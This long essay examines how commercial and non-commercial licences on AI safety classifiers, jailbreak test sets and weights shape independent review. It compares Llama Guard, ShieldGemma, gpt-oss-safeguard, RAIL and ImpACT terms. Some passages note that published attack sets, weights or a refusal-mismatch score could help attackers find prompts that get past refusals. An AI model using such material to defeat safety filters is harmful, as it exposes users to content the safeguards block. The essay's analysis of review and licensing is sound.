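# Licensing and commercial restrictions on AI safety research: competitive advantage against scientific review

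## What a usage notice can and cannot restrict

AI safety research studies how AI systems cause harm and how developers can prevent it. Besides papers, it produces datasets, test sets, code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour) and classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories such as harmless and harmful). These are called safety artefacts. Developers often attach a usage notice, which states who may use the artefact and for what. Some notices are open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, including commercial ones. Others let academics examine the artefact but require companies to buy a licence. Such terms bring in money but also limit who may check whether a safety claim is true.

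Suppose a developer trains a classifier to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce what its makers trained it to refuse. The developer announces that the classifier blocks 99% of attacks and publishes a paper, the code, the classifier's weights and the attacks used to test it, all under the notice "academic review permitted; commercial use requires a licence". The example is invented, but real safety releases carry broadly similar licences. How far to trust the 99% figure depends largely on independent review, meaning checks by people the developer neither employs nor controls.

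### Why a developer would charge companies

A rival that could copy the classifier free would protect its own chatbot without paying for the researchers, data labelling and computing behind it. The Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explained the economic argument for restricting commercial use in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case about telephone listings. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 directories into a database. It sold the discs to the public for about $150, for non-commercial use only, and charged businesses more. The court reasoned that with a single price, ProCD would have had to charge well above $150, and a household that valued the listings at $200 might have stopped buying. If the only profitable price had been one that suited businesses, households would have lost the product altogether, and businesses would have paid more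 too, because nobody else would have shared the cost.

The same argument applies with academics in place of households. A developer that cannot charge companies may charge everyone, or it may publish nothing. Secrecy is a realistic option. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal guide whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that developers commonly keep training data, weights and know-how confidential and patent only selected improvements. So free release to all may not be the fair comparison for the example notice.

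The argument does justify a charge for putting the classifier into a product, but it gives much less support to a charge for checking the 99% figure. A company that tests the classifier, reports the result and deletes its copy has taken no customer from the developer. The developer can reply that it cannot see whether the company deleted anything. The ProCD court faced a similar difficulty, because a shop cannot tell by looking which buyers are commercial users. It is easier to exclude all companies than to police what they do. Unlike in the telephone case, the fee can also harm people who had no part in the negotiation. If it keeps a rival from adopting a classifier that works, the rival's users go without the protection.

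The restrictions discussed so far are commercial, meaning they limit access or use to protect revenue or a lead over rivals. A hazard restriction is meant to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. The developer might have hazard reasons too, since its attack set may include prompts that get past the model's safeguards, and anyone with the weights can test new attacks in private until one succeeds. But the example notice would be a poor way to prevent misuse, because it opens the files to any academic and to any company that pays. A developer worried about misuse would ask who the recipient is and how they will store the material, and could then let vetted reviewers work under secure conditions. Protecting revenue requires only a promise that the reviewer will not build the artefact into a product.

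In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) distinguish terms that forbid competition from "responsible use" terms that forbid harm. They expect judges to be more hostile to the terms against competition, which they consider bad policy either way.

### What each legal tool reaches

A usage notice is enforceable only to the extent that a legal right supports it. In the United States, no single right covers an entire AI system, and different components fall under copyright, patent, trade secret and contract law.

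Copyright protects expression, here the wording of the paper and the code as written, but not what the paper explains. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction, excludes procedures, processes, methods of operation, discoveries, and facts such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* adds formulas and algorithms to the list. A rival's engineer may therefore read the paper, work out how the classifier operates, and write and sell a new version without infringing the developer's copyright.

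Whether copyright protects the attack set is less clear. According to Chambers, an original selection or arrangement of data may attract a thin copyright that does not extend to the underlying data, and material that a model generated without a human author is unlikely to qualify at all. An attack set written largely by a machine might therefore have very little protection. The answer could differ in the European Union, which, unlike the United States, has a separate database right that protects investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents.

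A patent can cover the method itself, so it could stop the rival who rewrote the classifier from scratch. A usage notice cannot create that right. The developer has to apply for a patent and might not get one. In *Recentive Analytics v Fox*, as Chambers reports, the Federal Circuit held that applying generic machine learning to a new field, without improving the machine learning, is not eligible for a patent. A classifier built by standard methods on new data looks vulnerable to that reasoning, although the US patent office has since become more permissive. The applicant must also disclose enough for a skilled person to make the invention work. The office's appeal board rejected one application that revealed neither the algorithm nor how the system produced its scores. It upheld another that identified the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and the training method. This requirement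 helps reviewers because it puts a description of the method on the public record, even though the patent restricts the method's use.

Trade secrecy covers only what the developer has not published, so it cannot protect the published weights. Training data the developer kept back, or the threshold at which the classifier raises an alarm, can remain trade secrets for as long as they have value from being unknown and the developer takes reasonable steps to guard them. Secrecy does not protect them from someone who works them out, because the U.S. Code (2021) excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from the "improper means" that make taking a secret unlawful. National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering Software, Without More, Not Trade Secret Misappropriation in California* describes a suit in which the court dismissed a trade secret claim even though the defendant had allegedly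 taken software apart in breach of its user licence and built a competing product from what it learned.

A contract can restrict almost anything, but it binds only the people who agree to it. Zeidenberg, the defendant in the ProCD case, had bought the cheap consumer discs and resold the listings over the internet. The Seventh Circuit assumed that the database had no copyright but still enforced the non-commercial licence, because the software displayed the terms on screen and would not run until he accepted them. The court reasoned that copyright is a right against the world, while the licence would not bind someone who found a disc on the street. Thomas G. Field came to accept the outcome but thought this reasoning inadequate, since a contract that every possible buyer must sign looks much like a right against the world. Courts have also become less willing to follow ProCD. Henderson and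 Lemley find judges in the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, more ready to strike down contract claims that recreate a copyright where Congress gave none.

The developer in the example probably has contracts with the people who download the model if it makes each of them click "I agree" first, but it may have none if the notice is only in a text file beside the weights. Henderson and Lemley note that users regularly re-upload open-weight models (those whose creators release the weights to the public) with the licence changed or missing. Meta at first sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

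### Why the status of weights is uncertain

Reviewers need the weights more than any other part of the release, but the legal status of the weights is the least settled. Chambers reports that, as of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights.

Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. The first is that US copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights, much as an image generator, rather than its user, determines the details of a picture. The second is that weights are functional. They amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright excludes procedures.

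Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no human typed it or could read it. That is a reasonable argument for protecting a file of weights against wholesale copying. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from a program that people wrote line by line, while weights have no such source text. Their argument seems stronger under the statute, but no appeals court has had to decide between the two.

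*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests another basis for copyright in model weights. If weights are a compressed version of the training set, then copyright in the training set may extend to them, or they may be a new work derived from it. According to the paper, it is an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters makes the trainer an author. Henderson and Lemley observe that AI companies have a reason not to press the compression theory, because copyright owners use it to argue that the models themselves infringe. Copyright more clearly covers the code that runs a model, but a user can usually load the same weights with other software.

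Licence drafters have responded by granting every right that might apply. OpenMDW 1.1, a licence that the Linux Foundation released in May 2026, grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains. This lets a publisher give everything away without knowing which right applies, but a publisher that wants to withhold something needs a right that exists.

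A notice can still deter researchers even if it is doubtful that a court would enforce it. By the end of 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce its terms of use, yet they report that some companies had used terms to intimidate researchers looking for vulnerabilities. For example, the image-generation company Midjourney warned users that it would "come find" anyone whose knowing infringement cost it money, at a time when researchers were testing whether such models reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney dropped the sentence after the researchers objected. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that unfamiliar, custom-written licences create a legal risk that standard open-source licences do not. A cautious company lawyer may well advise against using the classifier even if the developer would lose in court.

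### Five reviewers

The example notice does not define "commercial". Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind a widely used family of public licences, defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* stresses that the test depends on the use, not the user, so a company can make non-commercial uses, a charity can make commercial ones, and not every educational use qualifies as non-commercial. The definition includes "primarily" because hardly any activity is free of commercial connections.

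The definition only loosely matches ordinary understanding. In a survey for Creative Commons, the organisation counted 87% of creators as agreeing with its definition, but only 43% called it essentially the same as their own.

The notice also has a problem that the Creative Commons text does not. Its first half, "academic review permitted", seems to describe a kind of person or institution, while its second half concerns a purpose, so some reviewers fall under both halves and some under neither.

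A university group funded by a company is still academic, and if it plans to publish an assessment of the 99% claim, its primary purpose is probably non-commercial. That conclusion changes if the funder sees the results early and uses them to choose a product. Sponsored research raises the same problem under the terms of AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model.

Under the Creative Commons test, a non-profit evaluator's charitable status does not determine whether its work is non-commercial, and a fee from a laboratory weighs against treating it that way. A developer that pays for an evaluation of its own classifier can give the evaluator permission, but the evaluator then depends for income on the company it is judging. If a rival laboratory pays for the evaluation to decide whether to adopt the classifier, the work serves commercial advantage and needs a licence.

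The notice may not shut out a laboratory's own safety team. Creative Commons rejects the idea that every use by a for-profit body is automatically commercial, so a team that tests a competitor's classifier and publishes the results can argue that its use is non-commercial. That argument fails once the results feed into its employer's product, and a team inside a company can rarely promise that they will not. Freedom Defined's *The non commercial provision obfuscates intent* argues that in unclear cases the only way to find out is to ask the rights holder, which defeats the purpose of a public licence. When the rights holder is a developer whose safety claim is under review, requiring its permission also gives it some control over who tests the claim.

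If a bank hires a freelance consultant to vet the classifier, the consultant is using it commercially. Vetting it unpaid in their own time is probably not commercial use, even if a good write-up later attracts clients.

The notice neither permits the government institute's review nor requires a licence for it, because the institute is not academic in the usual sense and does not seek profit. The effect of this gap depends on whether copyright or contract law applies. Under copyright, the institute would need consent to copy the code because, as the Seventh Circuit put it, "silence means a ban on copying". Under contract, it owes only what it promised, and it promised nothing about non-commercial work by governments. If copyright does not protect the weights, the institute may be free to run them but still need consent to copy the program that came with them.

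### Four levels of review

"Review" in the notice is as vague as "commercial". It can mean reading the paper and the code to check whether the method is sound and whether the 99% figure follows from the data. It can mean rerunning the test by loading the published weights, feeding in the published attacks and counting how many the classifier stops. It can also mean attacking the classifier with prompts that the developer never tried. A classifier that stops 99% of a fixed list may stop far fewer once people write prompts specifically to beat it, and rerunning the test cannot show this. Finally, review can mean testing the classifier on real users, whose traffic includes prompts that no test set contains and who may be paying customers annoyed by false alarms.

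The notice restricts reading least. Copyright does not cover ideas, and Creative Commons points out that even its non-commercial licences do not restrict uses the law allows without permission, such as quotation for criticism where that counts as fair use. Rerunning and attacking require copying the files, and a licence can set conditions on copying. US law exempts good-faith security research from the ban on breaking technical locks, but the exemption does not cancel a contract. A licence requirement is most plausible for deployment. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that building a model into a product for customers may carry duties that internal use does not.

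The table applies the Creative Commons definition to the example notice and assumes that each reviewer accepted its terms.

| Reviewer | Reading | Rerunning | Attacking | Testing in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group with company funding | Yes | Yes, unless the work mainly serves the funder's business | Same as rerunning | Perhaps, on a free campus service |
| Non-profit evaluator paid by a laboratory | Yes | With the developer's consent; licence needed if a rival pays for its own benefit | Same as rerunning | Licence needed if on a company's product |
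| Laboratory's own safety team | Yes | Arguable if only to publish; otherwise licence needed | Same as rerunning | Licence needed |
| Freelance consultant | Yes | Yes if unpaid; licence needed for a client | Same as rerunning | Licence needed for a client |
| Government institute | Yes | Notice silent | Notice silent | Notice silent |

Universities have the clearest permission to test the classifier, but they seldom run chatbots with many users. Companies that run such chatbots need a licence before testing the classifier on them. This kind of restriction therefore most limits evidence from widely used chatbots, which academics are least able to supply.

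### What fewer reviewers might cost

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the classifier has a serious flaw and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that *n* reviewers all miss it is then 0.95 to the power *n*. With 40 reviewers, that is about 13%, so the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 87%. If the notice cuts the number of reviewers to 10, the chance of finding it falls to about 40%.

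It is more useful for the public to know how likely a flaw is when reviewers report none. Suppose there was a 30% chance of a flaw before any review. By Bayes' rule, the chance that one remains after a clean review is the probability that a flaw is present and missed, divided by the total probability of a clean result. With 40 reviewers, this is 0.3 × 0.129, or about 0.039, divided by 0.039 + 0.7, or about 5%. With 10 reviewers, it is 0.180 divided by 0.880, or about 20%. A reader told that "independent reviewers found nothing wrong" should therefore consider a flaw roughly four times as likely if there were 10 reviewers as if there were 40.

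The model leaves out a good deal, above all differences in reviewers' skill and resources. Ten reviewers who each had a 19% chance of finding the flaw would be about as likely to catch it as forty with a 5% chance each. The effect of the notice therefore depends on whom it keeps out. Ten reviewers with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of detecting the flaw between them. Adding the thirty missing reviewers would raise that to 56% if each had a 1% chance, while adding one well-equipped company team with an even chance would raise it to 70%. The strength of the case against the restriction depends on these probabilities, which nobody has measured for a real classifier.

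A lack of resources can also limit the reviewers whom the notice permits. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), distinguishes releasing a component from making it accessible. It estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced numerical precision, took at least eight specialised processors and $200,000 up front, before the cost of servers. A classifier is likely to be far smaller, but a reviewer who wants to attack it together with the chatbot behind it has to run both. Code can also depend on libraries that only the developer's staff can use, so that outsiders can read it but hardly run it. In his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, argues that an open-source licence does not put a system within reach of people who lack the data,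 computing power and expertise to operate it. Removing the notice would therefore not increase the number of reviewers from ten to forty if the other thirty could not afford the work or had no interest in it.

Assuming that the reviewers are independent is also generous. Reviewers who learned the same techniques and download the same attack tools will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, forty identical reviewers find no more than one would, and a clean result lowers the 30% only to 29%. Company engineers who see different attacks every day might add more than their number suggests, because they would miss different things.

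The calculation also assumes that once somebody finds a flaw, everybody knows about it. A rival has a strong motive to look for flaws, but it may share them only with its own engineers or exaggerate them in public. A university group that hopes for more funding from the developer has reasons to soften its criticism.

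## Licences on AI safety datasets and classifiers

The invented notice is stricter than the terms on most published safety datasets. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 text datasets for testing or improving the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The datasets cover bias, toxic language, harmful instructions, jailbreaks and hazardous tendencies such as power-seeking. The team published a first list of 44 on a website in January 2024, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found another 49 by following references in the papers behind those 95. They ended the search on 17 December 2024. Two team members checked each candidate, and they recorded 23 facts about every dataset they kept, including its licence.

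The MIT licence, which allows almost any use, covers 58 of the 144 datasets (40%). Apache 2.0, a similar licence that also grants patent rights, covers 23 (16%). Another 43 (30%) use a variant of the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which requires users to credit the source. Fifteen (10%) use CC BY-NC, the version that forbids commercial use. Two have stricter custom licences and 15 have no licence. These figures add up to 156, so Röttger and colleagues presumably counted the non-commercial datasets among the 43 as well.

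Formally, the 15 datasets without a licence are at least as closed to companies as the non-commercial ones, and they are closed to academics too, because copyright law generally requires permission for reuse. Most of the missing licences are probably oversights. When Röttger and colleagues wrote to the creators of unlicensed datasets, at least five added a licence. Still, the unlicensed and non-commercial datasets together make up about a fifth of the total.

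A non-commercial licence hinders checking more when it covers a test set than when it covers most other artefacts. Röttger and colleagues classify 112 of the 144 datasets as made for evaluation only. A company would most obviously use such a dataset to test its own chatbot before release. The public should want this testing, but it also helps the company sell a product, so it may well count as commercial under the Creative Commons definition.

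### Which datasets developers use

The review covers only data that anyone can download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two websites for sharing code and models, so it is weak evidence of how open safety testing is overall. To find out which datasets developers use, Röttger and colleagues read the documents accompanying the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a public chatbot leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen releases reported a numerical safety result. Thirteen reported a result on at least one open dataset, and between them they used only 14 datasets. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, appeared in eight releases, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, in six. Anthropic's collection of attacks on chatbots appeared in three, as did ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, which both measure toxic text.

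Eleven of the 16 releases relied at least partly on test data that the developer had not disclosed, and three of them (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) relied on such data alone. Outsiders cannot rerun these tests, whereas a university can rerun one that uses a non-commercial dataset. Judging by these releases, secrecy was a more common obstacle to review than licensing. Developers may have a good reason to keep test questions private, such as preventing models from training on them. The figures are from mid-2024, and practice may have changed since.

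### What a rival may do with three classifiers

Classifiers often come from companies with products to protect, and the terms for classifiers vary more than those for datasets. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two classifiers on 29 October under the Apache 2.0 licence. The user writes a content policy in plain language, and the model classifies messages according to it. A rival laboratory may test these classifiers and publish the results, and may also put the classifiers into a paid product. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the download page for the larger model, recommends the licence for commercial deployment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says that a usage policy applies alongside the licence.

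McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) point out in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* that most models under open licences like Apache are only open-weight, and that their makers may not have released the code and data behind them. A reviewer needs the training data to check whether a classifier was trained on its test questions.

Google's ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images as safe or unsafe, has a custom licence. The *ShieldGemma 2 model card* requires users to log in and accept that licence before downloading the files, though Google processes requests immediately. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, permit anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. They contain nothing about benchmarking or publishing results, and Google claims no rights in the model's outputs. A rival may therefore again test the model, publish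 results and deploy it, but under more conditions. It must avoid a list of prohibited uses and include the same restrictions in an enforceable agreement with anyone who receives a copy. If it trains its own model to imitate ShieldGemma 2's outputs, the restrictions apply to that model as well.

Google also keeps some control after release. It may restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. If a user breaches the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* allows the company to update the list of prohibited uses from time to time. A reviewer who has published a result that embarrasses Google might worry that Google is the first to decide whether the reviewer has breached the terms. However, the terms require Google's belief to be reasonable, and in practice it could hardly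 disable a copy on somebody else's computer.

Google has since moved its newest general-purpose models to a standard licence, Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). But it built ShieldGemma 2 on the older Gemma 3, and the page for an earlier classifier, *shieldgemma-2b*, still lists the custom licence. Google's latest general-purpose model therefore has freer terms than these two safety tools.

Meta's Llama Guard 4, which checks users' prompts and chatbots' answers, has the most unusual restrictions of the three. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, users must request access to the Llama Guard models, which Meta distributes under its community licence. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* links Llama Guard 4 to the Llama 4 edition of that licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, effective from 5 April 2025, lets most companies use, modify and distribute the models free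 of charge. It does not forbid them to publish test results, and it lets them use the Llama name where customary in describing the model.

The exception is for very large companies. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4 came out, it must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse for any reason. Meta had set the same threshold in its Llama 3.2 licence in September 2024. Until Meta agrees, the company is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights", including running the model. The clause seems aimed at stopping giant competitors from building products on Meta's work, but as written it also stops their safety teams, which are among the best equipped to find flaws, from testing the Llama Guard classifier. The clause does not apply to someone who receives the model as part of another company's finished product, so a giant rival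 could still attack Llama Guard through a chatbot that contains it, though it could not inspect the weights that way.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there, although they may still use products that contain such models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as natively multimodal, so the exclusion appears to cover it. If it does, a professor in Milan has fewer rights to examine the classifier than a start-up in California, whereas an "academics only" notice would favour the professor.

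These restrictions have not kept all companies from testing Llama Guard 4. Red Hat AI ran it on several public datasets and published the scores beside those of its own compressed version. On one list of harmful strings, the original model flagged about 71%. Red Hat wanted to show that compression had reduced accuracy only slightly, and it had no evident interest in auditing Meta's claims. But anyone choosing a classifier can use the 71% figure, and a plain non-commercial licence might have deterred Red Hat from running the test.

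The table sets out what a rival laboratory may do under each set of terms. It includes a CC BY-NC dataset for comparison.

| Artefact | Terms | Test it | Publish the result | Deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset under CC BY-NC | Creative Commons 4.0 | Yes, if not mainly for commercial advantage | Yes, on the same condition | Permission needed |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
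| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma terms, April 2026 | Yes, within the prohibited-use policy | Yes | Yes, if it passes the restrictions on |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 licence, April 2025 | Yes, unless over the user threshold or, apparently, based in the EU | Yes, if it may test | Same as testing, with a "Built with Llama" notice |

### Responsible AI Licences

The lists of prohibited uses in the Google and Meta terms are part of a wider practice. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) to a 2018 proposal. Many research teams could not afford a lawyer to draft an agreement for each model, so they had to either release it with no limits on use or not release it at all. A ready-made licence with a list of prohibited uses let them release a model and still restrict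 how it was used.

A licence of this kind lets people use, and often adapt, the artefact if they comply with "behavioural-use clauses", which prohibit particular uses. McDuff and colleagues collected 77 such clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 types. Almost all the licences prohibit discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, also prohibits using it to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A roboticist who released software under one of these licences wanted a clause against destroying people or property, which a licence written for text models would be unlikely to include.

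The name of a RAIL licence indicates what it permits. OpenRAIL allows any use that its behavioural clauses do not forbid, including commercial use. ResearchRAIL allows only research, and plain RAIL is for proprietary releases. The behavioural clauses restrict hazardous uses, and ResearchRAIL adds a limit that could be meant either to reduce hazards or to protect revenue.

The behavioural clauses could cause trouble for reviewers even in the open version. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will write disinformation has to try to make it write some. McDuff and colleagues found that nearly all the clauses prohibit the use, some with caveats. On a literal reading, a successful attack on the safeguards might break the licence. A court would probably consider the tester's purpose, but a short exception for good-faith testing would remove the doubt. The problem is smaller for a classifier, which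 outputs only a label.

The share of licensed models on Hugging Face that used RAIL licences rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24%, or 41,700 models, by January 2024. The later study by the same group covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had licences. It put the RAIL share at 12% and the open-source share at 62%. The group describes adoption as still growing. The number of models with RAIL licences has probably grown, but their share seems to have fallen, unless the two studies counted differently.

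### The ImpACT licences, clause by clause

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit, designed the ImpACT family of licences for data and models, and releases its code under ordinary open-source licences. AI2 rates each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determines what recipients may share.

At every level, recipients may install the artefact, use it and make derivatives for their own benefit. The definition of a derivative is deliberately broad and includes a modified dataset, a model trained on the data, and an application that contains the model. All users must obey a list of use restrictions. These terms are the same for companies as for other users, so a rival may test even a high-risk artefact internally.

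AI2's licences differ first in what they allow recipients to distribute, which AI2 defines as any external use or sharing. Recipients of a low-risk artefact may distribute both the original and their derivatives. At medium risk they may distribute only their derivatives, and at high risk they may distribute neither. A rival could therefore build a medium-risk classifier, but not a high-risk one, into its product, because the product would count as a derivative.

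Anyone who distributes the licensed material must write the use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the next user, credit AI2 and state what they changed. Before releasing a derivative, they must complete a short public form called a Derivative Impact Report, which gives their name, the derivative's intended use and how they made it. If a user breaches the licence and does not fix the breach within 30 days, AI2 can end the user's rights. If the breach is of the use restrictions, AI2 may also announce it publicly.

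The high-risk terms allow reviewers to test a model but make it harder for them to share the evidence. If a researcher showed that a small change to a model's weights removes its safeguards, they could describe the change in a paper. Giving the altered weights to another team would count as distribution, so that team would have to get the original from AI2 and repeat the work. This is slower, but it keeps a working copy of a dangerous model from spreading, and the delay seems worth accepting where the hazard is real. The weakness of this arrangement is that AI2 assigns the risk rating itself.

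According to McDuff and colleagues' 2025 study, AI2 first licensed Dolma, a large training dataset and one of its main releases, under an ImpACT licence and later switched to an open data licence. The switch allowed AI2 to release the models it had trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0. Dolma is general training data, so the case shows only that passing restrictions downstream can hinder the institute that wrote them.

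### When developers choose their own terms

McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where anyone could assemble a RAIL licence. The user first chose between open, proprietary and research-only terms, then named the artefact. Every licence included ten behavioural clauses, and the user could add up to 15 more. The site opened on 13 March 2024, and the team downloaded the data on 16 May 2025. Of the 308 licences the team analysed, more than half covered models and nearly half covered source code. Users chose research-only terms more often than either open or proprietary terms.

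That result is weaker evidence of a general preference than it may look. The study reports no percentage for the research-only group, so it might have been barely ahead. The site offered no ordinary open-source licence, so everyone who used it had already decided they wanted restrictions. Few of the artefacts the study names are safety tools, and the others include maritime vision models, self-driving software and medical sensing. The team excluded every licence with "test" in its name to remove practice runs, which would also exclude a real safety test set with that word in its title. Creating a licence also does not prove that anyone released something under it.

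The study also did not ask users why they wanted research-only terms. A university group might fear misuse, hope to sell a licence later, or feel that its code is not ready for customers. The interviews in the 2024 study give some idea of motives, but they covered only four developers. A common theme was that they wanted to release their work openly but worried about what others might do with it. One said the team lacked the expertise and resources to adapt a licence.

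Some individual authors explain their choice of licence. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) describes a tool for checking whether a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous biology question goes deeper than its wording. The tool labels the model's answer, measures which internal features were active while the model produced it, and scores the mismatch between the two. An attacker could use the same score to search for phrasings that get past a refusal. DeLeeuw rejected the MIT and Apache licences because they provide no penalty for such misuse, and chose the Hippocratic License 3.0, which prohibits uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. DeLeeuw also added 13 optional modules, one of which bars use in autonomous weapons.

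A civil lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone willing to build a biological weapon, so restricting access to the data is probably more useful protection than the licence's legal terms. Of the tool's 75 test prompts, 53 are public under CC BY 4.0, and the 22 closest to real hazards are available only to users who sign a statement accepting the licence. DeLeeuw reasonably presents the legal terms as one layer alongside such technical controls. The stated reasons all concern misuse rather than revenue.

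The project also shows why reviewers need the prompts. In the original test, Google's Gemma 2 model refused none of the 22 hazardous prompts and answered all of them evasively. DeLeeuw then used another AI model to generate 100 prompts with more explicit wording in the same category, and Gemma 2 refused 67. Much of the first result came from the prompts' vague wording. A software bug had also mislabelled 29 of the 75 original answers as refusals, which DeLeeuw corrected by judging the saved answers again. An outsider with only the paper's summary figures would have had little chance of catching either problem, but one who signed the statement could at least examine the prompts.

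Stewart's *PEACE AI Framework License* is a simple example of a commercial restriction by an independent author. The notice, last revised on 26 May 2025, puts the framework under CC BY-NC 4.0. Stewart welcomes its use for education, research and personal study, and asks anyone who wants to sell a course or book based on it to get permission. This restriction is understandable, since courses and books may be the only way an independent author can earn money from such work. It is less clear whether a company may try the framework on its own systems and report how well it worked. The licence restricts use according to its purpose, but Stewart's plain-language summary refers to use "in a commercial setting", which would cover most of what a company does.

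### Licences that become open source later

A developer that mainly fears competitors could forbid competing uses and allow other commercial use. *Fair Source Software in the AI age* (Whitacre and Zee, 2026) describes licences of this type, which the authors' employer, the software company Sentry, helped to create. Under a Fair Source licence, anyone may read, run, modify and distribute the code as long as they do not use it to compete with the owner. After a delay, the code becomes open source. Sentry's own software had no licence when it began in 2008, then an open-source licence and a more restrictive one before the company wrote its own. Sentry launched Fair Source in 2024.

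In the invented example, such a licence would let a bank's consultant test the classifier for a client and let a rival's safety team publish an attack on it, because neither would be selling a competing classifier. The developer would still have time to earn back its costs before the licence converted to an open one. The conversion would not require a later decision, so it would happen even if the developer lost interest or went out of business. For scientific review, this is clearly better than a ban on commercial use.

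A time-limited ban on competing use does less for adoption. A rival that uses the classifier to protect its own chatbot may or may not be competing with the developer, depending on whether the developer sells the classifier, a chatbot or both. If the licence counts that use as competition, the rival's users go without its protection until the ban ends. The classifier could also lose much of its value in the meantime, because attackers keep inventing new prompts. Datasets seem to last longer. The five open datasets that Röttger and colleagues found most often in 2024 model releases all dated from 2020 or 2022, so a delay of a year or two would not have kept them out. But they regard that reliance on old datasets as a weakness, because some of the datasets no longer resemble the way people use chatbots.

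A safety developer could adapt the model by permitting all testing and publication from the first day, defining competition narrowly and setting a short delay. It could also let rivals use the classifier to protect their users, as long as they did not sell it separately. Letting rivals use it would reduce the developer's lead, and a company that depends on having the safest chatbot might refuse.

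Whitacre and Zee also describe how AI coding agents could make any such licence harder to rely on. A Cloudflare engineer used them to rebuild the interface of Next.js, a popular web framework, within a week, with existing tests as a baseline to match. The head of another software project then joked about making its own tests private, and some people took him seriously. Next.js has a permissive licence, so the rewrite was allowed, but the same method could in principle get around a ban on competing use by producing new code. Whitacre and Zee conclude that Fair Source remains viable, though they work for the company behind it and so have an interest in that conclusion. Reviewers of safety tools need public test suites, but these could also help competitors build substitutes, so developers may start to withhold tests they would once have published.

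### Whether restricted tools receive less testing

Neither *SafetyPrompts* nor the licence-generator study measures whether people evaluate restricted safety tools less often than open ones. Röttger and colleagues count both licences and uses but do not report how the two relate.

The 14 datasets used in model releases are too small a sample to show whether developers avoid non-commercial licences. If licences made no difference, the 14 would be a random draw from the 144 with respect to licence, and about 1.5 of them would be non-commercial. The chance of drawing none would be about 20%, so even a complete absence of non-commercial datasets could easily be luck. The sample also leaves out testing done outside model releases. Academic papers might use the non-commercial datasets heavily, and companies might run them internally without telling anyone.

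Even in a larger sample, the datasets would differ in ways other than their licences. Older and better-known datasets attract more use whatever their licence. Authors may also be more inclined to restrict datasets they expect to be valuable, which would hide some of the licence's effect. A study that followed the same artefact before and after its terms changed would be more informative. Research on Celera's genome data did this for individual genes.

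AI developers change licence terms often enough that researchers could study how the terms affect independent evaluation. According to McDuff and colleagues' 2025 study, the image generator Stable Diffusion went from a licence with behavioural clauses to an open-source one and back, and DeepSeek released its V3 model with such clauses but R1 under the MIT licence. Because V3 and R1 are different models, it would be hard to separate the effect of the licence from that of the model. A cleaner test would compare the number of independent evaluations of a safety classifier published before and after its owner changed the licence but not the weights.

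## AI benchmarks with questions kept private

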